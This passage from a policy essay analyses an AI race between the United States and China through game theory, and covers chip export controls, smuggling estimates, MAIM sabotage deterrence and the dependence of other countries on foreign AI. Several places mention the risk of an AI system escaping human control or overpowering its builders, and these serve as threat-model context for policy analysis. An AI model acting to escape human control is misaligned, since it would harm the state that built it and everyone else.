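If its rival restrains, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state can secure the 3 alone, because it controls only its own choice.

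Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous for the racer as well, because an AI system that escaped human control would harm the country that built it along with everyone else. Lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, while racing is still the best reply to racing. What a state should do therefore depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to hold back. If the rival restrains with probability p, the average payoffs are:

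- Restraint: 3p
- Racing: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is the better choice when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which is true when p is above one half. In the original game, the expected payoff from racing was 1 + 3p, which is always more than 3p, so no amount of trust would have made restraint the better choice.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth T, and T is less than 3, restraint is the better choice when p, the chance that the rival will restrain, is above 1/(4 − T). That threshold is one in three when T is 1 and two in three when T is 2.5. Fear of being left behind also raises the threshold. If racing alone is worth 2 but restraining alone is worth −3, because the winner could dictate terms, the threshold rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

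Both governments in this game fully control their own conduct but cannot choose the outcome, as premise 3 describes. The game gives premise 4 less support. In the first version, a state has a strong reason to race whatever it believes about its rival, but in the second, its decision depends on that belief, which may be wrong and which the rival can change.

The game simplifies by treating each state as a single player, although American AI companies also race against one another. It offers only two choices, while a real government can slow down a little and see what happens. It also ends after one move. Suppose instead that the first version continues after each round with probability d, and that each state will race forever once the other has raced. Cheating then gains one extra point immediately and loses two in every later round, so restraint is worth keeping up when d is at least one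 third. But this requires that a state notice the cheating and have a later round in which to punish it, which it would not have if the first country to build some system gained permanent dominance.

### Is a race to superintelligence worth winning?

Advocates of racing expect that kind of dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States and its allies to build it first, with a large enough lead to use some of it for safety. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

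In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumption that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because rivals would keep pace if their spies could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if they could not.

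An AI system able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would give that country a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, which would leave the least time to learn how to control it. Even if its builders kept control, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power over their own country, although the project was meant to defend democracy.

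Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, like the second version of the game. They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 10p is greater than 1 + p, which means when p is greater than 1/9. The threshold is this low because the payoff for mutual restraint is set at 10, a number chosen for illustration.

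They also describe a case in which racing would be rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider just as bad. They would go ahead. If they came to believe that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5 per cent, they would stop, even though their own technology was no safer.

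The argument has less force against someone who expects the advantage to be large but not decisive. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would let anyone safely attack a nuclear power. Nobody could rehearse a strike that had to destroy every weapon at once, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from computer networks. If Fearon is right, a country that comes second can still deter an invasion. A rival then has less reason to attack American data centres, which weakens one of Katzke and Futerman's objections, but the United States also has less need to race. Premise 4 is therefore hard to defend whether or not the advantage is decisive, because the assumption that makes falling behind intolerable also makes racing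 extremely dangerous.

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster and more open race might be safer. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how capable rivals are and governments can easily miscalculate. Miles Brundage answers that speed is the danger, since companies and countries under pressure cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's case depends on openness, but governments that think they are in a military race tend to hide what they have.

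### How badly states have judged their rivals

In the trust dilemma, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. American intelligence agencies have had enormous resources for estimating this, yet they made some of their worst errors about the most important weapons.

| Subject | What American officials believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | In September 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date | The Soviet Union had tested one on 29 August 1949 |
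| Soviet long-range missiles | In August 1958, analysts thought there could be 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four were ready to launch in September 1961 |
| Iraqi nuclear sites | In January 1991, air planners had two on their target list | UN inspectors later found more than 20 |
| Iraqi chemical weapons | In October 2002, analysts thought Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents | Investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in 1991 |

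The 1958 estimate fed the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead. Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting about his rockets, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Satellite photographs showed within a year that the gap was strongly in America's favour. Kennedy's administration still went on to plan 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara, his defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviets were planning.

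The two errors about Iraq are connected. After 1991, analysts knew that Saddam Hussein had hidden a large nuclear programme from them, so in 2002 they tended to take a lack of evidence as a sign that he was hiding weapons again. Saddam had destroyed his weapons but was reluctant to look defenceless, especially to Iran. The United States invaded in March 2003, partly to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

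Governments can judge a rival's AI more easily in one respect, because anyone can test a model once a company releases it, but they cannot test the models a laboratory keeps to itself. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, American officials cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to check who their customers are. A mistaken belief about a rival could also become self-fulfilling. Suppose each side has a 0.7 probability of showing restraint but believes its rival's probability is 0.4. In the trust dilemma, both should show restraint given the true figure, but their mistaken beliefs will lead both to race, and each will then take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

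### Races against rivals who were not racing

Fear of a rival led to the Manhattan Project but does not explain why it continued. Scientists urged President Franklin Roosevelt to study the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942, the German army gave up trying to produce a bomb in time for use in the war. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had seized documents showing how little progress the Germans had made. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned that Germany no longer had a bomb programme. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had never been close to making one.

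President Richard Nixon made the opposite choice in 1969, when he ended the American programme for offensive biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders later expanded theirs in secret. Nixon could act alone because he had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones. His decision shows that a government can hold back while its rival builds a weapon, at least when it considers that weapon inessential. Leaders who expect AI to decide future wars would find the same choice much harder.

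### The American controls on AI chips

A state can influence a rival's programme by delaying it, redirecting it or making it more expensive, but it controls the programme only if it can decide whether the rival gets the capability at all. The United States' main tool for affecting China's AI development is its export controls on advanced chips, introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later.

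The United States has since both loosened and tightened its policy. After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. In January 2026 officials began reviewing applications case by case, but not for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. They approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By May they had approved the sale of 272,000 AI chips. Some of the buyers were on a Pentagon list of companies that help China's armed forces, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

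Chinese officials then kept most of the chips out because they wanted their companies to depend less on American technology, even though those companies were short of computing power. In August they began admitting H200s case by case. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

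These decisions are hard to reconcile with premise 4. A government with no choice but to race would be unlikely to sell its rival the most important input. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, even pressed his staff to approve sales faster, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Commercial interests played a part, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months. There is also a strategic case for the sales. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. American and Chinese officials were each choosing among several goals, including staying ahead in AI.

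A new American rule took effect on 19 November. Before then, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres without breaking the law. The rule has two main parts, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
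- Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce secretary had judged that those five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get licences. The export bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Agencies usually write their own rules, so the White House may have wanted a stricter policy than the officials who had been approving the H200 sales did.

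### How many chips smugglers get through

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. It estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips was smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all China's computing power for AI.

The researchers estimated the figure in two ways. First, they counted chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They adjusted for false allegations and assumed that outsiders detect about a quarter of smuggling, though the share could be from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, they estimated the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each sold, which gave 700,000.

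In the largest criminal case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia equipment to a front company that passed most of it on to China. In another case, the Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspections found about 86,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Neither case proves that all the missing chips reached China.

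Other estimates are lower but within the same range. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and a ChinaTalk analyst later reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

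On 3 December, Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), and said no company could stop this alone. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of endangering national security for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In November, lawmakers had urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop buyers from redirecting legally exported chips to China (China Money Network, 2026, *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*).

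Smuggling on this scale means many chips get past the controls, but the controls still have an effect. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price, and buyers cannot count on a steady supply or on repairs.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

In December 2026 the best public AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Such comparisons cover only released models. The leading American laboratories have stronger models they haven't released, so the real gap could be larger.

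It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from export controls, because American companies were already ahead when the controls began and have more money and customers. But the shortage of chips has clearly hurt Chinese laboratories. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek's failed attempts to train a model on Huawei chips, described earlier, also suggest Chinese substitutes were not good enough in 2025.

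Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips. Chinese companies are much closer to their American rivals than that share would suggest, because more efficient algorithms and distillation from American models help them make up the difference. US export controls have influenced China's programme and probably delayed it by some months, but have not given the United States control over what China builds.

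The US government has even less influence over a Chinese model once it exists. The government's voluntary framework for testing new models depends on companies wanting its goodwill, and a source told Axios that China does not care about its goodwill. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, officials have considered other measures, such as making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. These could limit the use of Chinese models in the United States but would not stop anyone in China from developing them.

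The gap is also relevant to premise 4. A country that is seven months ahead could pause for three and still be ahead, unless its rival sped up. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly to allow such a pause. The United States therefore has some room to slow down alone, but a single American company has much less, because its closest competitors are other American companies.

### Threats and sabotage

A state can also threaten a rival or damage its programme directly. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons.

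| Target | What outsiders did | What happened next | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1988 | American officials demanded the closure of a research reactor after a Taiwanese scientist revealed secret weapons work | Taiwan shut the reactor | Control |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret programme | Disputed |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered an attack, then agreed a deal that froze plutonium production | The deal collapsed after eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 | Delay |
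| Iran, 2009–10 | Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium | Short delay |
| Iran, 2025 | American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites | An early intelligence report estimated a delay of months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years | Delay |

The clearest success was against Taiwan, an ally that relied on the United States for its defence and so could hardly refuse. The United States has no such leverage over China. The raid on Osirak may even have backfired. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear programme, argued in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that the attack persuaded Saddam to commit to building a bomb.

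The huge data centre behind a large AI training run is easy to hit. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they could resume from the last copy, on other machines if necessary. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States would also be an attack on a nuclear power, and none of the countries in the table was a nuclear power at the time.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

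Some strategists hope the threat of sabotage could keep rivals in check without anyone having to carry it out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could always strike back.

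Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to stop it. They might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the great powers are already close to this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by building data centres away from cities and agreeing on what would provoke each kind of response.

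Suppose that, in the first version of the game, a state racing alone faces a chance s of successful sabotage, which would leave it with a payoff of 1 instead of 4. Its average payoff is then 4 − 3s, which falls below the 3 it would get from mutual restraint once s is above one third. Sabotage can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma even if it isn't certain to succeed. But mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so the two sides would still need some confidence in each other.

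Critics doubt that a country could detect the danger in time. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack because its submarines would survive, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival finishes building the AI. Countries haven't agreed on how much progress would justify acting. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in 2025 that states would struggle to see a rival's progress and could not be sure that sabotage would stop it for long. An algorithmic breakthrough would not show up on a satellite photograph. Hendrycks replied that deterrence has never required perfect information, and that a state could watch for a specific warning sign, such as a rival preparing to hand all its AI research to AI systems.

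The other worry is that the threat could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Brundage warns that leaders who think a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection edited at RAND and Perry World House, points out that this could happen even if the leaders were mistaken, as leaders were about Iraq. He also notes that cyberattacks and sabotage are hard to deter by threatening to retaliate, because the victim may be unable to tell who carried them out.

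If MAIM worked, each state would have something like a veto over its rival's most ambitious project. A state could not direct its rival's research or make it safer, and it would have to accept the same veto over its own. No government has publicly admitted to sabotaging another country's AI training, so it is not known how long such an attack would delay a project.

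## What control is left to countries that depend on foreign AI?

China and the United States can speed up or slow down their own AI programmes, but most other states neither build frontier models nor make the chips that run them. A decision by the US or Chinese government, or by a company, can therefore change which AI these states' hospitals, businesses and armies can use. These states keep their legal authority at home, and a few make things that the great powers need. But a supplier can cut off their access to models within hours, while even the best placed of them would need months or years to retaliate.

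### Where the dependence lies

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. They find that national strategies tend to list familiar end products, such as language models, but omit the materials, packaging and networking hardware behind them. Six broad layers are enough to show who could cut off whose supply.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Who could cut supply, and by what route |
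|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML (Netherlands), with optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf (both German) | The Dutch government, by refusing an export licence, and the US government, because the machines contain American technology |
| Chips | Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them, and SK Hynix and Samsung supply the memory | The US government, through export controls, and Taiwan and South Korea, through their own |
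| Data centres | Local firms or foreign companies building on the country's soil | The US government, by withholding new chips or attaching conditions to them |
| Cloud services | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | The US government, through sanctions, and the companies, by ending contracts |
| Models run by their developer | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The US government, through an order like the one of June 2026, and the companies, by blocking a country's users |
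| Updates and new versions | Each model's developer | The developer, by keeping the next version to itself, and its home government, by restricting exports |

American law applies to the first two layers even when nothing is exported from the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States requires licences for certain goods that foreigners make with American technology. In 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Commerce Department applied the rule to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, so chip factories anywhere needed an American licence to supply them.

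The same powers apply to friendly countries. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which his successor rescinded, sorted the world into three tiers. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) explains that 18 countries had almost unrestricted access to American chips, 25 adversaries had almost none, and everyone else faced a cap. According to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), the licensing rule of November 2026 singled out Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia, where the data centre industry is booming.

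Computing power is very unevenly spread. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving roughly 18 per cent for all other countries. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

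Hosting a data centre gives a government only limited control over AI. Liu and Turobov distinguish between the activities of a country's own firms and those that take place on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, and its own firms carry out one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither domestic firms nor activities on its territory give a government control by themselves. A government could seize a foreign company's servers, but it would still need the company's software and, within a few years, replacement chips.

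Cloud services can also stop because of a law that the customer's country had no part in making. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. India did not recognise the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The suit probably worked because Microsoft wanted to protect its large business in India. A small country with few customers would have less leverage.

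### How the June shutdown looked from Europe

European governments had wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos well before the American order of June 2026. The model can find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists, so a government that has it can repair its systems before someone with a similar model attacks them. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it, and EU institutions openly demanded access. In June Anthropic widened Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with defenders, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The shutdown followed, and when officials first let Mythos 5 return, they approved only American organisations to use it.

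On 4 July Politico reported, in an account relayed by The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, that these events were a concern ahead of the NATO summit in Ankara, due to open on 7 July. An official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and predicted informal talks alongside the summit. The US State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to AI models.

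The report records what people expected before the summit, and most of them had a position to promote. But it shows that NATO's members, who have promised to defend one another, had no agreed rule about who could use the most powerful tool for cyber defence. In November NATO agreed with OpenAI to cooperate against cyberattacks, according to Euronews' *NATO ile OpenAI’dan siber saldırılara karşı yapay zekâ işbirliği* (2026). The agreement may get the alliance better tools, but the supplier is still an American company that must obey American orders.

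The American columnist Ross Douthat drew the same lesson as many foreigners. If economies come to run on models made and regulated in America, he wrote in The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), the US government "will control the on-off switch". The June order strongly suggests that Washington could coerce its allies this way, since it took effect immediately and treated British and Russian users alike. But because it also cut off Americans and lasted 18 days, it is poor evidence that Washington meant to do so.

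Competitors saw a chance to win customers. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

### National AI programmes

A country can respond by building its own AI. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees, then about $1.25 billion. By late 2025 the programme had secured about 38,000 GPUs for researchers and start-ups to rent at subsidised prices. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. Even if every GPU in the Indian programme matched an H100, the programme would have about 0.2 per cent of that capacity.

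India's national programme is far too small to compete at the frontier. Most of its chips are American designs, so India still depends on Nvidia, although its start-ups may no longer need an American cloud company. Frazier notes that models perform markedly worse in languages such as Punjabi, Thai and Arabic because English dominates the training data. A national programme can correct this, and it also trains engineers who can test a foreign model and keep a domestic one running in an emergency.

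Many national models are built on models that others developed. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and the developers of 40 of those disclose how they made them. Seventeen teams started from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and four did both.

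### Open-weight models

A downloaded model appeals to countries worried about being cut off because nobody can switch it off from abroad. An employee of the AI company Reflection, writing in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), compares downloading a model to owning AI instead of renting it.

Open-weight models are also good. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The Chinese company Zhipu released one of these leading models, GLM 5.2, on 13 June, the day after the American shutdown began, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. A European company that lost access to Fable 5 that Friday evening could have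 downloaded a substitute the next day, if it had the hardware to run it.

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which is a problem if China restricts access to them. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that China was a provider of international public goods in AI, the Atlantic Council reported. But earlier that month, Reuters had reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) to discuss restricting foreigners' access to their most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026). The options went as far as forbidding public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

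CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft export controls of October as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models. The draft is milder than that title suggests, since it would simplify licensing for open-source exports, but officials could still refuse a licence. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a crackdown since January 2025, yet the open releases have continued.

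If Beijing cut off foreign access to new Chinese models, the copies already abroad would still work, but they would become outdated. A country whose best model was six months behind the frontier would be 18 months behind a year later, unless it could improve the model on its own or find another supplier. That delay could matter a great deal in cyber security, where attackers would be using newer models.

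Free models can also create dependence. A second Lawfare article compares them to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies built Ethiopia's telephone network. Ethiopia came to depend on the network, and needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power over it. The comparison fits best where a country takes Chinese chips, cloud services and engineers along with the model. A government that only downloads the weights can later switch to an American or French model, though it would have to test and adapt the new one.

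### Bargaining with lithography machines

The Netherlands has more leverage than any other small country because its government decides where ASML may export its chip-making machines. Since 2019 it has not allowed ASML to export the most advanced type to China. Chinese firms remain several generations behind in this technology, according to the World Economic Forum's article on the myth of AI sovereignty, even though China has spent $150 billion, partly on copying it.

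That is effective control over a rival's options, but the Dutch government adopted the policy after heavy American pressure. It would find the same leverage much harder to use against the United States. ASML makes an essential part of its best machines, the light source, in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off the supply. Refusing to supply TSMC would hurt Nvidia, but also ASML, Taiwan and every European company that buys chips. It would also work slowly, because existing machines would keep making chips, whereas the US government took one evening to stop Europeans from using Fable 5.

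In September 2025 the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology abroad. Its legal authority was clear enough, but Nexperia packaged most of its European-made chips in China, and in October Beijing blocked their export. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers depended on them and warned within weeks that production lines might stop. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

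Supply links therefore work best as a deterrent. The Netherlands is unlikely to deny American laboratories chips, but an American official considering cutting off Dutch users has to weigh what the Dutch might do to later orders. Most countries have no comparable leverage, because a state that hosts data centres or mines a common mineral is easier to replace than the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

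### Is AI sovereignty a myth or a danger?

The World Economic Forum article argues that full independence is neither achievable nor worth having. The United States is spending nearly $12 billion to reproduce Taiwan's advanced chip production in Arizona, but the chips will still be a generation behind Taiwan's when all the factories are running. The European Union's Chips Act aims to raise about $50 billion, much of it for older kinds of chips. By the time a new factory reaches today's standard, the leading companies will have advanced further. The article advises countries to become indispensable at one thing, as the Netherlands did.

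Frazier raises a different objection. He distinguishes strong AI sovereignty, in which a country gets everything domestically, from a weak form in which trusted allies supply part of it. He fears that if many countries pursue the strong form, defence ministries will direct the work, military projects will crowd out medical ones, and each country's precautions will alarm the others. This is Herz's security dilemma applied to supply chains. He would prefer agreements under which countries share technology by default, accept inspections and get better access to chips in return.

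Both arguments are strong against complete self-sufficiency but weaker against building only a fallback. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that countries in Biden's middle tier would build modest AI capabilities that would give them "sufficient strategic autonomy", even though they could not hope to match the United States.

A domestic alternative to foreign AI could be worthwhile even if it is worse, because it limits what the supplier can demand. Let V be the value to a country of using the best foreign AI, and F the value of its best alternative. Losing access would leave the country worse off by V − F, so it should never concede more than that to keep access. If V is 10 and the country has no alternative, the supplier can demand concessions worth up to 10. An open-weight model on domestic servers might be worth 7, which would lower the limit to 3. These numbers are only illustrative,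 and F depends on preparation. A hospital that needs six months to switch systems has almost no alternative in the first week.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario by European AI researchers and investors, similarly argues that a continent with a meaningful share of the world's computing power is harder to coerce. It projects that Europe will have only about 5 per cent in 2031, against about 15 per cent for China. That would not be enough to train many frontier models, but it could run a great many copies of existing ones, which is what a country needs most if it is cut off from foreign AI.

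Frazier's alternative also has a practical weakness, because it depends on the supplier keeping its promises even when it is frightened. That has been harder to assume since June 2026. A country with a fallback takes less risk in signing such an agreement, so modest independence may be more compatible with Frazier's agreements than he suggests.

### How far AI resembles oil

Governments that talk about sovereign AI often have in mind a strategic resource that a nation owns and controls, like oil. Iran's experience shows that owning the oil was not enough. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the British company that had run the fields withdrew its staff and Britain organised a boycott. Production fell from 242 million barrels in 1950 to under 11 million in 1952. Iran had authority over the oil but could not sell it. Other exporters that took over their fields in the 1970s had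 more trained staff and more buyers, and the oil kept flowing. A government that seized a data centre today would be in a position closer to Iran's in 1951 than to that of the 1970s exporters.

The comparison between energy and AI is less helpful for a country that imports them. In October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands. Oil companies redirected tankers from elsewhere, so the shortages in those two countries were about as bad as in other importing countries, though all of them paid far more for oil. An AI company, by contrast, can block users in one country without cutting off its neighbours. Members of the International Energy Agency keep oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, but a country can't stockpile answers from a model on someone else's servers. The nearest equivalent to a reserve is a copy of an open-weight model, which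 doesn't run out as oil does but loses value as better models appear.

### What dependent countries could offer a global scheme

The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could use their control over chipmaking equipment, optics, specialty chemicals, chips and memory to help enforce a global scheme. Together, they could refuse to supply any country that rejected inspections, a far stronger threat than any could make alone. Such a refusal would mainly affect future chips, though, and the United States and China already have millions.

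Countries that host data centres could admit inspectors to them. Trading countries could check cargo and share customs records. A mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures has already pointed to large-scale smuggling. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 15 October 2026. Officials said the shipment lacked the required permission to travel onward, but would not name its destination.

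None of these countries could stop a training run in California or Beijing, or recall a model after its release. They would struggle even to police chips on their own territory without help. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported on 1 December that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had told parliament that officials could not properly enforce the new American rules because they lacked records of who was buying the chips. He has asked the United States for the buyers' names.

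## Is government control shrinking as AI spreads?

Premise 5 is that governments are losing what control they have over AI. This is true of finished models, because people can copy them endlessly and reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power each year. The premise is weaker for the most advanced models. Their developers still need very large data centers filled with chips that only a few factories make, and governments have been gaining legal powers over these developers.

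### Fifteen ways to lose control

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, makes the most systematic case that government control is shrinking as AI spreads. In it, Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should.

Barnett starts with a regime he thinks could work today. Governments would ban any training run above a set number of operations. To enforce the ban, they would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Each state would also let others check its compliance. People could keep using existing models. He then lists 15 developments that could break this regime and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

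| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Tampering with chip monitoring |
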